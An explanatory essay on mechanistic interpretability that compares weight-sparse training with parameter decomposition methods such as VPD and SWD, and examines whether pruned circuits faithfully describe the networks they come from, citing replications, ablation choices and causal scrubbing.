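Researchers can measure circuit size at a given loss for many versions of a constraint and see whether they are moving in the right direction. This is a good answer to the claim that a wrong guess about the constraint gives almost no feedback, although the measurement does not show which detail of the constraint is wrong. Smaller circuits also count as progress only if they describe what the network does, and someone who doubts that they do will not accept circuit size as a measure of it.

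One commenter, who has a different theory of how networks compute, had not expected minimising the number of non-zero weights to match the form that networks naturally take. After a first look at the results, the commenter said they were perhaps better than predicted. This is weak evidence, though the commenter's earlier doubt gives it some weight.

The 100-to-1,000-fold figure is poor evidence that sparsity severely impairs a network, because it includes the inefficiency of processing scattered zeros on hardware designed for dense blocks. That inefficiency would exist even if sparse connections matched the subject matter perfectly. A better test would compare the losses of sparse and dense models that perform the same number of multiplications by non-zero weights. If the sparse models did as well or better, the problem would lie in the hardware and the training procedure, not in sparsity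 itself.

The trade-off between capability and interpretability can also change. OpenAI reports that larger models can be both more capable and more interpretable than smaller ones, so a constraint that severely weakens a small network may do less harm to a large one. Some heavy constraints, such as the sparse attention of Draye and colleagues, reduce capability very little.

A defender of the dilemma could answer that sparse attention must match the real structure of language. That may well be true, but if harm to performance is the only test of whether a constraint matches, no result could refute the argument. Testing it requires a way to tell whether a constraint matches before measuring its effect on performance.

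The comparison with drawing a map blind is also not quite fair because, as another commenter noted, the training data already puts the network in contact with the world. A constraint on the number of connections does not specify what those connections should represent. It is more like choosing the symbols for a map than guessing where the streets are. Learning from data does not guarantee a good result, however, since the random forests also learned from data and were still a mess. Data does not help much if the constrained model cannot represent the patterns in it.

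### Splitting the weights of an ordinary network

It is safer to impose a constraint that might be wrong on the explanation than on the network, because redoing an analysis takes less work than training a new model. An explanation of an ordinary network also describes a model that people use, so researchers don't need to build bridges from a sparse model to a dense one.

Parameter decomposition follows this approach. It leaves the trained network unchanged and writes its weights as a sum of simple components, chosen so that only a few of them matter on any one input. For example:

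$$\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&-1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\1&0\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\0&-1\end{pmatrix}$$

The first component reads the first input and adds it to both outputs. The second component reads the second input, adds it to the first output and subtracts it from the second output. On the input (3, 0), the second component contributes nothing, so removing it still gives the right output, (3, 3). All four weights in the original matrix are non-zero, but this input needs only one of the two components.

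Such a split is not unique, so the method needs rules for choosing one. The first version, Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition, came out in January 2025. As *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* explains, it trains the components to have three properties:

- They add up to the weights of the original network.
- As few of them as possible are needed on any given input.
- Each one is simple, which means that it involves few matrices and has low rank in each (a rank-one matrix reads a single direction and writes a single direction).

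On each input, the method estimates how much every component matters, keeps the $k$ most important ones and trains them to reproduce the network's output. Each component is as large as the whole network, so splitting a model of 67 million parameters into 1,000 components would take 67 billion parameters. Researchers have to choose $k$ in advance, and the method finds the right components only if they choose well. It also estimates importance from gradients, which are often misleading.

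### Random removal and deliberate attack

The stochastic version, from June 2025, solves the memory problem by splitting individual matrices into rank-one pieces called subcomponents. A 768-by-768 matrix has 589,824 entries, but a subcomponent takes only 1,536 numbers, 768 for the direction $V$ it reads and 768 for the direction $U$ it writes. A matrix can have more subcomponents than rows or columns, which allows the method to separate computations in superposition.

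Instead of fixing $k$, the method trains a small network to predict the causal importance $g_c$ of each subcomponent on each input. An importance of 0 means that one should be able to remove the subcomponent, wholly or partly, without changing the output. An importance of 1 means that it has to stay. To check the predictions, the method multiplies each subcomponent by a random number $m_c$ between $g_c$ and 1, giving new weights

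$$W' = \sum_c m_c\, U_c V_c^\top, \qquad m_c \in [g_c,\, 1]$$

Training rewards low importances but also requires the network with weights $W'$ to give the same output as the original.

Random removal is stricter than removing all the unimportant parts at once. Suppose one subcomponent adds 5 to an output and another subtracts 5. Removing both changes nothing, so both would seem unimportant if we only removed them together. Removing only one changes the output by 5, so a method that tries different combinations has to treat both as important.

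*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* tested its method on toy networks with known mechanisms. The method recovered the right mechanisms in all the toy models used to test an earlier method, and in two harder ones where the earlier method had struggled. Researchers cannot check sparse training of language models this way, because nobody knows the right mechanisms in advance. But success on toy models does not show that larger networks contain mechanisms of this kind.

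Random removal can also miss errors that usually cancel. If 100 supposedly unimportant subcomponents each shift an output by 0.1, half upwards and half downwards, removing random amounts of each typically changes the output by about 0.3, but removing only the 50 that shift it upwards changes it by 5.

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, therefore added an adversary that searches for the most damaging combination. They call the method adVersarial Parameter Decomposition, or VPD. Its objective has five terms:

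$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{VPD}} = \beta_1 \mathcal{L}_{\text{adversarial}} + \beta_2 \mathcal{L}_{\text{stochastic}} + \beta_3 \mathcal{L}_{\text{importance}} + \beta_4 \mathcal{L}_{\text{frequency}} + \beta_5 \mathcal{L}_{\Delta}$$

The first two terms measure how much the output changes under adversarial and random removal. The third keeps the importances low. The last shrinks $\Delta$, the difference between the original weights and the sum of the subcomponents. The method adds $\Delta$ back as an extra component so the total always equals the original weights, but treats it as a component that should always be removable.

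The frequency term discourages the method from merging unrelated mechanisms. Suppose two mechanisms are each active on 100 tokens, but never on the same one. If their sum still has rank one, merging them doesn't change the importance term, because one subcomponent is active at a time either way. The frequency term multiplies each use of a subcomponent by the logarithm of one plus its total use. Up to a constant, the penalty is then $200\log_2 101$, or about 1,332, for two separate subcomponents and $200\log_2 201$, or about 1,530, for a merged one. Bushnaq and colleagues still saw signs of merging in some decompositions, where a subcomponent seemed to do one job when its input was strongly positive and an unrelated one when it was strongly negative.

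### How much of the network the parts recover

VPD decomposed all 24 attention and MLP matrices of a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, trained on the Pile, a large collection of text. It did not decompose the tables that turn tokens into vectors and back. It ended up using about 10,000 subcomponents. On average, 205 of these, or 2.1%, have an importance above zero at any given token.

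The next question is how well the model works with only those parts. Bushnaq and colleagues report both the loss and the share of the original training compute after which the model had reached the same loss:

| Parts in use | Loss | Share of training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents, without $\Delta$ | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Random removal of unimportant parts | 2.84 | 26.9% |
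| Only parts with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Only parts with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

With only the parts to which VPD assigns any importance, the model predicts text about as well as it did 12% of the way through its training. This compares well with the roughly 10% recovered in earlier work when a sparse autoencoder replaced one layer of GPT-4, although comparisons between different models are rough. But the explanation is missing at least part of what the model learned in the rest of its training.

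The adversary does more damage. After it has searched for harmful combinations for 20 steps, the model's predictions differ from the original's by a KL divergence of 0.83, where 0 would mean identical predictions. The divergence rises to 3.8 after 80 steps and 25 after 160. A model that gave every token equal probability would score at most about 11, so after 160 steps the predictions are much worse than uniform guessing. Bushnaq and colleagues say that the decomposition is clearly not robust to attacks this long, though they do not think complete robustness would necessarily be desirable. A powerful adversary might find combinations that fail for reasons unrelated to how the network normally works.

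When all four MLP layers were replaced, VPD did less damage to the model's predictions than transcoders did for a given number of active parts, under all three ways of counting the parts. This advantage disappeared when the methods were trained on the same objectives, but the transcoders then did worse on an objective they had not been trained on.

The subcomponents tend to be active on recognisable kinds of text. In the attention layers, they usually span several heads, which could explain why single heads are hard to interpret. For example, one pair of subcomponents in the second layer detects "it" together with a verb such as "is". Bushnaq and colleagues also used what they had learned to edit the model by hand, changing how it predicts words about emotions. This is useful evidence for their account of the weights, since an incorrect account would be a poor guide to changing them.

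### What sparse training still offers

Supporters of sparse training can reply that VPD also trades accuracy for simplicity. A weight-sparse model predicts less well than a dense model trained with the same compute. VPD leaves the original model's predictions intact, but its simple account of the model predicts less well than the model itself.

The subcomponents that VPD finds are also large. Each one reads and writes along dense directions, so it takes 1,536 numbers in an attention matrix or 3,840 in an MLP matrix. The 205 subcomponents active at a token therefore contain between about 310,000 and 790,000 numbers. People can say what a subcomponent does by looking at the text that activates it, without reading all of these numbers. But it isn't practical to follow a computation through individual connections, as someone can in a weight-sparse circuit.

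In a dense network, some connections between features may exist only because the features overlap in superposition, so an analyst has to decide which connections are useful and which are interference. According to leogao, the main advantage of sparse weights is that they guarantee few interactions and no such interference. He regards having to train a new model as an unfortunate side effect, and notes that other methods also try to make the interactions between features sparse.

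The deepest disagreement is about whether a dense network has simple parts to find. Bushnaq and colleagues assume that a typical network does not use all of its mechanisms equally on every input. If it did, they write, it could not be split into separate functional units. Sparse training does not depend on this assumption, because it tries to create a network that has such parts. Parameter decomposition also assumes that mechanisms consist of rank-one pieces and that few of them matter at a time, so the argument about wrong categories applies to it too. But researchers can still check these assumptions against the original network.

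### Sparse factors without sparse training

*Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, August 2026) combined the two approaches by looking for sparse connections inside dense weights. Its method, SWD, replaces a weight matrix $W$ with the product of two sparse matrices, $A$ and $B$. A dense matrix can sometimes be a product of much sparser ones. For example, a 4-by-4 matrix of ones has 16 non-zero entries, but it is the product of a column of four ones and a row of four ones, which have eight in total.

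The method chooses the two matrices to minimise the error on activations $h$ that the network produces on real text:

$$\min_{A,B}\ \mathbb{E}_h\,\lVert hW - hAB\rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert A\rVert_0 + \lVert B\rVert_0 \le K$$

Each column of $A$ and the matching row of $B$ form a rank-one unit, as in VPD, but each unit is limited to reading from a few channels and writing to a few others.

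Yan and colleagues first replaced a single MLP matrix in GPT-2. SWD came close to the original loss after a few thousand tokens, while transcoders and a modified version of VPD needed about a million. VPD with its original objective did not get close enough to include in the circuit comparison. At equal loss, the circuits built from SWD units also needed far fewer connections on all four tasks. The results were similar for one matrix of Qwen3.5-27B. Exact factorisations with dense parts needed more connections than SWD, so the advantage comes from sparsity and not just from splitting the matrix.

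They then used SWD to replace all 48 attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2 and compared the result with a model trained under a weight-sparsity constraint from the start. Each model had 26.8 million non-zero weights. SWD alone reached a loss of 3.90. Further training of the non-zero weights lowered the loss to 3.44, slightly better than the sparse-trained model's 3.45. SWD used 20.6 million tokens in total, while the sparse-trained model used 2.9 billion.

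The difference in tokens overstates the saving because it leaves out the text OpenAI used to train GPT-2. The comparison is right for someone who already has a dense model, but not for someone deciding how to train a new one. The further training also weakens the claim that SWD explains GPT-2, because it adjusts the weights to predict text without requiring them to do so in the way GPT-2 does. The version without further training, which only tries to reproduce GPT-2's matrices, predicts text much less well.

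The circuits were about equally small on two of the four tasks. On the other two, removing the circuit from the sparse-trained model barely affected its performance or even improved it, so the search had not found parts the model needed. Gao and colleagues had found that their circuits were necessary, but Yan and colleagues used a different method to find circuits and a much less sparse model. About 32% of its weights are non-zero, compared with about 0.1% in Gao and colleagues' sparsest models, so this is not a failed replication. The result suggests that mild sparsity imposed from the start has no clear advantage over sparsity added later, but it does not test the extreme sparsity that produced the simplest circuits.

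### What would count against each side

The cost objection would mostly disappear if someone could train a weight-sparse model for a few times the cost of a dense one. If it still cost a hundred times as much after serious engineering, the claim that the hundredfold figure is pessimistic would be wrong, although a readable model of moderate size might still be worth the money.

*Why not just train for interpretability* predicts that guessing and checking will not even get researchers "meaningfully closer" to the right categories. A series of constraints that each made networks easier to explain at the same loss would count against this prediction, especially if the explanations also predicted behaviour that nobody had used to find them. If new constraints instead kept making models worse without making them easier to explain, there would be little reason to continue the step-by-step approach.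 One failure would not be enough to abandon it, because leogao already accepts that activation sparsity starts to hurt beyond some point.

Bushnaq and colleagues propose a test for parameter decomposition. If the parts that a method selects do not reproduce the network's behaviour, the method has either missed important mechanisms or found spurious ones. Their own decomposition is incomplete by this test. A more serious problem for their approach would arise if the share of subcomponents needed on each input grew with model size, since that would suggest that ordinary training does not produce networks with separable parts.

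## Whether the small circuits describe what the network does

Adding constraints one at a time only works if researchers can tell whether each one helps, and their main measure so far is the size of the circuits that pruning finds. In the Anthropic Fellows Program, Jacob Drori tested how reliable this measure is by repeating the work of Gao and colleagues with smaller models. He found that the sparse models did tend to have smaller circuits, but that some of these circuits worked quite differently from the networks they came from (*weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, February 2026).

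### What the replication confirmed

Drori trained four two-layer transformers on 2 billion tokens of simple stories. One was dense and had 1.4 million weights. The other three had between 0.5 and 1.3 million non-zero weights, which made up between 1 in 64 and 1 in 500 of the total. He then pruned each model on three tasks:

| Task | Example | Answer | Sparse models with smaller circuits than the dense one |
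|---|---|---|---|
| Pronouns | "when leo ran to the beach," | "he" | All three |
| Two names | "when rita was at the house, alex hugged" | "her" | All three |
| Question marks | "why do you want that key" | "?" | Two of three, by a smaller margin |

This comparison is looser than the original, in which the sparse and dense models had the same pretraining loss. Still, it extends the main result from Python code to English.

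The circuits also looked interpretable. In the circuit for question marks, for example, an attention head detects questions by their word order. The head attends more to earlier tokens than to later ones, and it picks up a positive signal from words such as "why", "do" and "can" and a negative one from pronouns. The total is therefore positive for "do you", where the question word comes first, and negative for "you do", where the pronoun comes first.

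But Drori worked this out from activations in the pruned model, where everything outside the circuit is switched off. Some nodes from his circuits behaved differently when he looked at them in the original models.

### Nodes that change roles

One node in a question-mark circuit is negative on questions and close to zero on other sentences, and the circuit uses it to choose the punctuation. In the original model, the node's value at the end of a sentence does not predict whether the sentence is a question, so the node cannot be helping to choose the right mark.

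Drori found a similar change in the task with two names. In the circuit, one node is positive if the first name is female, and it makes "him" less likely. In the original model, the same node's value at the last token does not depend on the first name. This can happen because pruning removes most of the earlier nodes that a node's activation depends on. If one input carries the name's gender and another cancels it, removing the second makes the node detect gender, which it does not do in the intact network.

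His other example is less worrying. A node that is positive on male names in the original model becomes negative on female names in the circuit. Its value is higher for male names in both, so pruning may only have shifted the signal by a constant.

Pruning can also remove a step that the original network relies on. To choose between "he" and "she", one attention head in the original model attends strongly from the last token to the name. The pruned circuit has no query or key nodes, so the head attends equally to every token. The circuit still works because its value nodes respond strongly to names and hardly at all to anything else. If "when rita went to the woods," is seven tokens, the head passes on a seventh of the signal from "rita", which is enough to identify her gender. According to Drori, the original model could not have worked this way.

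Uniform attention alone does not show that a circuit misdescribes the network. The head that counts brackets in one of Gao and colleagues' circuits also averages over all tokens, but they confirmed a prediction of their explanation of the circuit in the unpruned model. Drori's circuit fails the corresponding check, because the head's attention in the unpruned model is far from uniform.

### A circuit for a nonsense task

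Drori next changed the pronoun task so that the correct next word was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. The correct continuation of "when leo went to the woods," for example, was "is". Ordinary stories would not teach a network this rule, yet pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes with a loss below 0.05, equivalent to giving the correct word a probability of about 95%. This target is demanding because the probability is measured against the model's entire vocabulary, not just one alternative.

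The circuit can exist because pruning has so many subsets to choose from. A network with only 1,000 nodes has more than $10^{57}$ subsets of 30. Some nodes carry information about the name, while others happen to make "is" or "when" more likely, and the search can switch off everything that would favour a sensible word. Choosing which nodes to keep is therefore a kind of training. Earlier researchers obtained good results on image tasks by taking untrained networks with random weights and masking parts of them.

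A commenter replied that if you search through enough oddly shaped bits of metal, you will eventually find one that works as a screw, but a screw's shape can still tell you something about its purpose. I think this is a fair point. The nonsense circuit does not show that every pruned circuit is spurious, only that good performance on a task is not enough to establish that the network contains a mechanism for it.

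The real pronoun task needed only about 10 nodes for a similar loss, which Drori finds somewhat reassuring. Circuit size would be more informative if researchers also routinely pruned for a nonsense version of each task. Needing a third as many nodes for the real task as for the nonsense version is some evidence of a real mechanism, but a small circuit would mean very little if both tasks needed about the same number.

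### Right answers from the wrong rule

The task with two names shows what can go wrong when an unfaithful circuit meets new inputs. The correct pronoun refers to the first name, so "when leo went to the shop, mia urged" should continue with "him". Drori pruned only on prompts in which the two people had opposite genders. On these prompts, two rules give the same answer:

- Use the pronoun that matches the first name.
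- Use the pronoun that does not match the second name.

The rules give different pronouns if both people have the same gender. If Leo goes to the shop and Alex, also male in this dataset, urges him to do something, the second rule gives "her".

The original model gave the correct pronoun an average probability of 89% on opposite-gender prompts and 81% on same-gender prompts, counting only "him" and "her", so it must rely mainly on the first name. Drori ran the pruning 100 times with different random starting points and orderings of the data, and 77 runs reached the target loss of 0.15. Many of the resulting circuits gave the correct pronoun a probability near zero on same-gender prompts, which shows that they followed the second rule, although the original model mostly followed the first.

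The model may give the second rule a little weight. The drop from 89% to 81% would be consistent with this, though it could have other causes. If the model does use the rule, pruning sometimes kept a minor mechanism and removed the main one, which would still be a serious error for anyone using the circuit to predict what the model will do.

Including same-gender prompts in the pruning data would presumably fix this case. But Drori knew which two rules to distinguish, and someone studying a less familiar behaviour might not. Variation between runs is also a problem, since someone who ran the search once could get either rule.

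### How normalisation helps a small circuit

The normalisation step at the end of the network is part of the reason so few nodes can do a task. Drori found that the residual stream is smaller in the pruned model, so rescaling it to the standard size enlarges whatever remains.

Suppose that many nodes in the original model together contribute 10 in the direction that favours the right word, while everything else adds a vector of length 30 at right angles to it. The whole vector has a length of about 31.6, so after rescaling to length 1 the useful part is about 0.32. Now suppose that a circuit keeps only a tenth of the useful part and almost none of the rest:

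| | Useful part | Everything else | Useful part after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 10 | 30 | 0.32 |
| Circuit | 1 | 1 | 0.71 |
| Circuit, with the original model's scaling | 1 | 1 | 0.03 |

The circuit seems to favour the right word more strongly than the full model does, although it contains only a tenth of what the model uses.

The last row shows the effect of a correction Drori tried. He ran the original model on each batch of text, recorded the values its normalisation layers divided by, and reused them in the pruned model. The circuits then had to be much larger to reach the same loss. He thinks this is in principle the right way to prune, since it stops the circuit from exploiting the rescaling.

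However, the correction did not reliably make the circuits more faithful. On same-gender prompts, circuits from a model with 3,072 residual channels generalised better with the correction, but those from a model with 1,024 channels generalised worse. Drori tuned the search once for each model and task and used those settings for all 100 runs, so lucky or unlucky settings could explain the difference.

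### What to put in place of the removed parts

Gao and colleagues fixed removed nodes at their average, whereas Drori set them to zero because that usually gave much smaller circuits. A commenter who had run similar experiments had generally found the opposite, so the better choice for circuit size may depend on the model and data.

Drori adopted zero ablation because it looked better than mean ablation on both circuit size and task loss. In hindsight, he thinks mean ablation might have given more faithful circuits, although they would have had about 100 nodes for a task as simple as choosing "he" or "she". Zero ablation may have made the explanations worse, and he warns against judging methods by those two measures alone.

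Mean ablation would not rule out all the problems he found. Freezing every key in a head at its average makes the keys the same at every position, so the head attends uniformly, as it does when the keys are zero. A search that uses mean ablation could therefore also drop an attention pattern the network needs.

*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) proposes another option, which is to replace a removed part with the constant that gives the lowest average loss. If a part matters only because later layers depend on receiving some constant from it, this method supplies a suitable one, so any remaining increase in loss comes from losing information about the input. The circuits it finds are smaller and have lower loss than those from earlier methods. Drori's results make this weaker evidence for the method than it once seemed, because a constant chosen to reduce the loss gives the circuit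 another way to do well without resembling the network.

Studies also differ in how they define a removed part. *Transformer circuit faithfulness metrics are not robust* identifies six ways in which ablation experiments differ and finds that faithfulness scores are very sensitive to them. One example is the best-known circuit in a language model, which identifies which of two people named in a sentence is receiving something. Its discoverers reported that it accounts for 87% of the model's preference for the right name over the wrong one. However, the post points out that they removed only attention heads outside the circuit and left all the connections between the remaining heads, including some that were not part of their explanation.

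Gao and colleagues also remove nodes rather than individual connections, though they say pruning connections directly would be better. The difference should matter less in their models, where most possible connections do not exist. After pruning, they rescale and shift each circuit's final scores to make its probabilities more accurate, but they are unsure whether this is justified in general.

A circuit can score highly without behaving like the network. Some of the Sparse Transformer's circuits give the expected word a higher probability than the full model does. Korznikov and colleagues attribute this to removing neurons that had lowered that probability.

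### What remains of the original result

Drori blames the pruning method and says his results have little bearing on whether sparse training itself is promising. A sparse network could have simple mechanisms that this kind of pruning misses. He proposes developing a good measure of faithfulness, changing the pruning method to satisfy it, and then checking whether sparse models still have smaller circuits than dense ones.

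Drori's findings apply more to some of Gao and colleagues' evidence than to the rest. Gao and colleagues studied three circuits by hand, and for the string and bracket circuits they also checked parts of the explanation in the intact network. Drori's misleading circuits would have failed those checks. But the claim that sparse models have circuits about 16 times smaller is based on an average over 20 tasks, and for most of those tasks the only evidence comes from pruning.

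The necessity test is only weak evidence that the small circuits describe what the network does. It shows that the circuits contain nodes that matter to the intact network, but a node can play a different role there than in the pruned circuit, and the test would not detect the difference.

An alternative is to check whether a circuit contains the most important nodes. Drori ranked nodes by how much removing each one increased the task loss, and his circuits did not include many of the top 20. He is not convinced this is a fair test, because many of the missing nodes were active on most inputs and may only have been keeping other activations in their normal range.

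### Causal scrubbing

A stricter approach is causal scrubbing, the activation-swapping test that Chan and colleagues proposed in 2022. Gao and colleagues describe two conditions an explanation must satisfy.

One condition is that we should be able to exchange activations in the parts the explanation includes if they supposedly mean the same thing. For example, we might claim that a neuron is positive inside a double-quoted string and that nothing else about its value matters. If its value is 0.8 in one such string and 2.5 in another, swapping the two values should not change how well the model does the task. If it does, the size of the activation carries information that the explanation leaves out.

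The other condition is that we should be able to replace the activation of any node the explanation leaves out with any value it takes on ordinary training data, without affecting the task. This is harder to satisfy than mean ablation. Suppose a neuron is at 10 on one input in ten and at 0 otherwise, and a later neuron responds only when the first is above 5. Mean ablation fixes the first neuron at 1, so the later one never responds. Causal scrubbing sets the first neuron to 10 about a tenth of the time, so the later one sometimes responds and we can see any effect on the task.

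In their abstract, Gao and colleagues say they validate their circuits "with considerable rigor", but in an appendix they state that the circuits are not fully faithful by the standards of causal scrubbing. In early experiments, causal scrubbing's condition on irrelevant nodes was by itself much harder to meet than mean ablation. For the condition on relevant nodes, they forced every node in a circuit to take one of only two values and measured the effect on the task. This worked for some tasks but not others.

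Those results, though noisy, also suggest a drawback of extreme sparsity. Using fewer non-zero weights makes circuits smaller, but at a fixed total size it tended to make nodes harder to reduce to two values, so a smaller circuit may contain nodes that each need more explanation.

Gao and colleagues defend mean ablation against two criticisms. The first is that it can put the network into a state that never occurs naturally. They reply that this matters only if the circuit depends on nodes that are supposed to be irrelevant, and that unnatural states should harm performance much more often than they help it. Mean ablation may therefore make circuits look larger than they are, but it is unlikely to make them look smaller. The second criticism is that averaging removes variation the network may need. They rely on the necessity test to make this less likely.

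Pruning searches through an enormous number of combinations of nodes for those that give a low loss, so the argument about unnatural states is less convincing than it would be if researchers removed nodes at random. Even if only one combination in a billion helps the circuit by accident, the search is designed to find it. Drori's nonsense circuit is an example of this with zero ablation, and the argument does not rule out the same problem when the search uses averages.

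### Letting an adversary choose what to remove

A commenter on Drori's post who works on parameter decomposition reported similar problems when pruning. The commenter said that removing many nodes at once from a large network can produce almost any result, because the search can remove combinations of important nodes whose effects cancel out.

The proposed remedy is to stop letting the search decide exactly what gets removed. It would work as follows:

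1. The search selects the nodes to keep.
2. An adversary decides which of the other nodes to remove and which to leave on, and looks for the combination that raises the loss most.
3. The circuit counts as sufficient only if it still does the task.

A weaker version removes a random selection of the other nodes. The two versions correspond to the adversarial and random removal that Bushnaq and colleagues use in VPD.

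The nonsense circuit could not pass this test, because the adversary can choose to remove nothing, and the intact network does not continue a story about Leo with "is". The commenter adds that the test would not need to correct for normalisation, presumably because a circuit that works only when the rest of the stream is nearly empty would fail once the adversary put some of it back.

The test might not always reject a circuit that follows the wrong pronoun rule. On opposite-gender prompts, the intact network gives the same answers as the circuit, so the test would reject the circuit only if the adversary found a partial removal that breaks it. Testing on a wider range of prompts would still be useful.

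A powerful adversary may also unfairly break a faithful circuit by exploiting random noise. To limit this, the commenter's group makes the adversary choose one removal scheme for a whole batch of inputs rather than tailor it to each one. It is still not obvious when to stop the attack, and even VPD's decomposition fails if the adversary searches for long enough.

Bushnaq and colleagues found that the adversary was important for identifying which nodes mattered in their own circuits. They think this casts some doubt on most other methods for finding circuits, which either remove nodes at random or look for the largest set that can be removed without changing the output. Their evidence comes from an ordinary dense model, so it does not show how many circuits from weight-sparse models would survive the adversary.

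### When several explanations fit

Even a perfect test of faithfulness might leave more than one explanation. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough to check every possible circuit. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1.

They found 85 different circuits that computed XOR perfectly without the rest of the network. They then looked for ways to interpret every neuron in these circuits as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, and found about 536 consistent interpretations per circuit on average. In total, this gives more than 45,000 explanations of a network with six hidden neurons.

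A neuron can have several interpretations because its activation can take values between on and off. Suppose its values for the inputs (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1) are 0.1, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9. If we count anything above 0.25 as "on", the neuron computes OR. With a threshold of 0.5 it copies the first input, and with a threshold of 0.75 it computes AND. Any of these interpretations may be acceptable if the later neurons are also consistent with it.

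The numbers overstate the disagreement somewhat, since two circuits count as different even if they differ by a single connection. The test for circuits is also permissive, because it removes the rest of the network and checks only the final answers. But Méloux and colleagues got a similar result with a stricter test that swaps internal states between inputs, much like the first condition of causal scrubbing. They tried only two candidate algorithms and found 159 ways to match them perfectly to the network's neurons, including some for each algorithm.

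*Paper Spotlight*, a blog post about this work, constructs an even smaller example. The network has three hidden neurons that act almost like switches. The first copies $x_1$, the second copies $x_2$, and the third is on only if both inputs are on. The output is 1 if

$$h_1 + h_2 - 2h_3 > \tfrac{1}{2}$$

The neurons' values can be combined in two ways:

| $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $h_1 - h_3$ | $h_2 - h_3$ | $1 - h_3$ | $h_1 + h_2 - h_3$ | Output |
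|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

If we describe the hidden layer with $h_1 - h_3$ and $h_2 - h_3$, it computes "only the first input is on" and "only the second input is on", and the output neuron is an OR gate. If we describe it with $1 - h_3$ and $h_1 + h_2 - h_3$ instead, it computes "the inputs are not both on" and "at least one input is on", and the same output neuron is an AND gate.

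This ambiguity depends on treating combinations of neurons as the parts. Weight-sparse training avoids some of it by making single neurons and channels easier to interpret. But Méloux and colleagues interpreted only single neurons in their circuit search and still found hundreds of interpretations for each circuit, so fixing the parts in advance is not enough to give a circuit a single interpretation.

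Choosing the simplest explanation may not settle which one is right. Méloux and colleagues report that sparsity did not single out one explanation in their experiments, and they doubt that one extra node is a good reason to reject a completely different explanation. The median number of circuit interpretations also grew with network size, from 38 when the hidden layers were two neurons wide to 910,000 when they were five neurons wide.

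Networks trained to compute several logic gates at once had fewer valid explanations, although the number stopped falling significantly after four gates. Language models learn far more than four tasks, so they could have fewer valid explanations than these toy networks. But Méloux and colleagues also found 3,209 valid circuits in just the last few layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones.

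Having several explanations of a network is a problem for someone who wants to predict or change its behaviour only when the explanations make different predictions. The two accounts of the XOR network are rearrangements of the same sum, so they make the same predictions even if someone changes the hidden neurons. Méloux and colleagues compare such cases to the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics, which describe the world differently but predict the same experimental results. In contrast, the two pronoun rules in Drori's experiment give opposite answers when both people have the same gender.

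Testing on new inputs can show that a rule is wrong, but it cannot establish that an explanation is faithful to how the network computes its answer. Georg Lange gives the example of two models that multiply correctly on every input, one by repeated addition and the other by the method taught in school.

Tools for explaining dense models can also produce this kind of error. Cross-layer transcoders replace a network's MLPs with sparse features that can write directly to several later layers. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows, on a toy network with a known mechanism, that they can turn a multi-step calculation into a sum of one-step calculations, which gives the right output but hides the intermediate steps. Drori had expected circuits from such tools to be more faithful than his own, because their pruning does not directly minimise the task loss,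 but he called for someone to check this.

Later work on weight-sparse models has begun to measure the effects of these choices. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) trains models with about 416 million parameters to predict steps in formal mathematical proofs. It varies the level of sparsity, the random starting point and the method of comparing circuits. Its sparsest models keep 10% of their weights, far more than the 1 in 1,000 that Gao and colleagues reached. *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable* instead tests explanations of single weights on the full training data, which avoids having to isolate a circuit for one task.

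## Which parts stay unexplained

Pruning can only find parts of a network that help with a task somebody has chosen. To estimate how much of a network stays unexplained, one can instead pick parts at random and try to explain each of them. Arnau Marin-Llobet and Stefan Heimersheim did this with single weights in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, which came out in July 2026. They tested four models:

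- the model of Python code that Gao and colleagues released, in which about 99% of the weights are zero
- one of Drori's sparse models of simple stories, in which about 98% are zero
- Drori's dense model, with the same architecture and training data
- Pythia-70m, a dense model with 70 million parameters that learned from general text

A weight of zero has no effect, so only the non-zero weights need explaining. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim sampled non-zero weights only from the MLP layers, so their rates do not cover attention or the embeddings. They also show one attention weight that a simple rule explains.

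Here, an explanation of a weight is a rule that specifies the tokens for which removing the weight changes the model's prediction. The rule does not have to cover what the weight contributes at those tokens.

### From a weight to a rule

For each weight, the procedure has three steps:

1. Run the model twice on the same text, once normally and once with the weight set to zero, and measure how much the two predictions differ at every token.
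2. Take the tokens with the largest differences, enough to account for 90% of the total, and show them to a language model (Gemini 3 Flash) with up to eight tokens of context on each side.
3. Ask the language model for 100 short Python functions that are true where the weight matters and false elsewhere, then score them all and keep the best.

The score depends on how the prediction loss changes when the weight works only at some tokens. Let $\mathrm{CE}_0$ be the loss of the intact model and $\Delta\mathrm{CE}$ the increase when the weight is zero everywhere. For a rule $f$, let $\mathrm{CE}_f$ be the loss when the weight works only where $f$ is true, and $\mathrm{CE}_{\neg f}$ the loss when it works only where $f$ is false. Then

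$$\text{recovery} = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{CE}_f - \mathrm{CE}_0}{\Delta\mathrm{CE}}, \qquad \text{inverse} = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{CE}_{\neg f} - \mathrm{CE}_0}{\Delta\mathrm{CE}}$$

Recovery is the share of the weight's effect that returns when the weight is active only on tokens where the rule is true. Inverse is the share that returns when the weight is active only on the other tokens. A good rule has a recovery close to 1 and an inverse close to 0, so each rule's score is the smaller of its recovery and 1 minus its inverse. A weight passes if its best rule scores at least 0.75 and is true for no more than half of all tokens.

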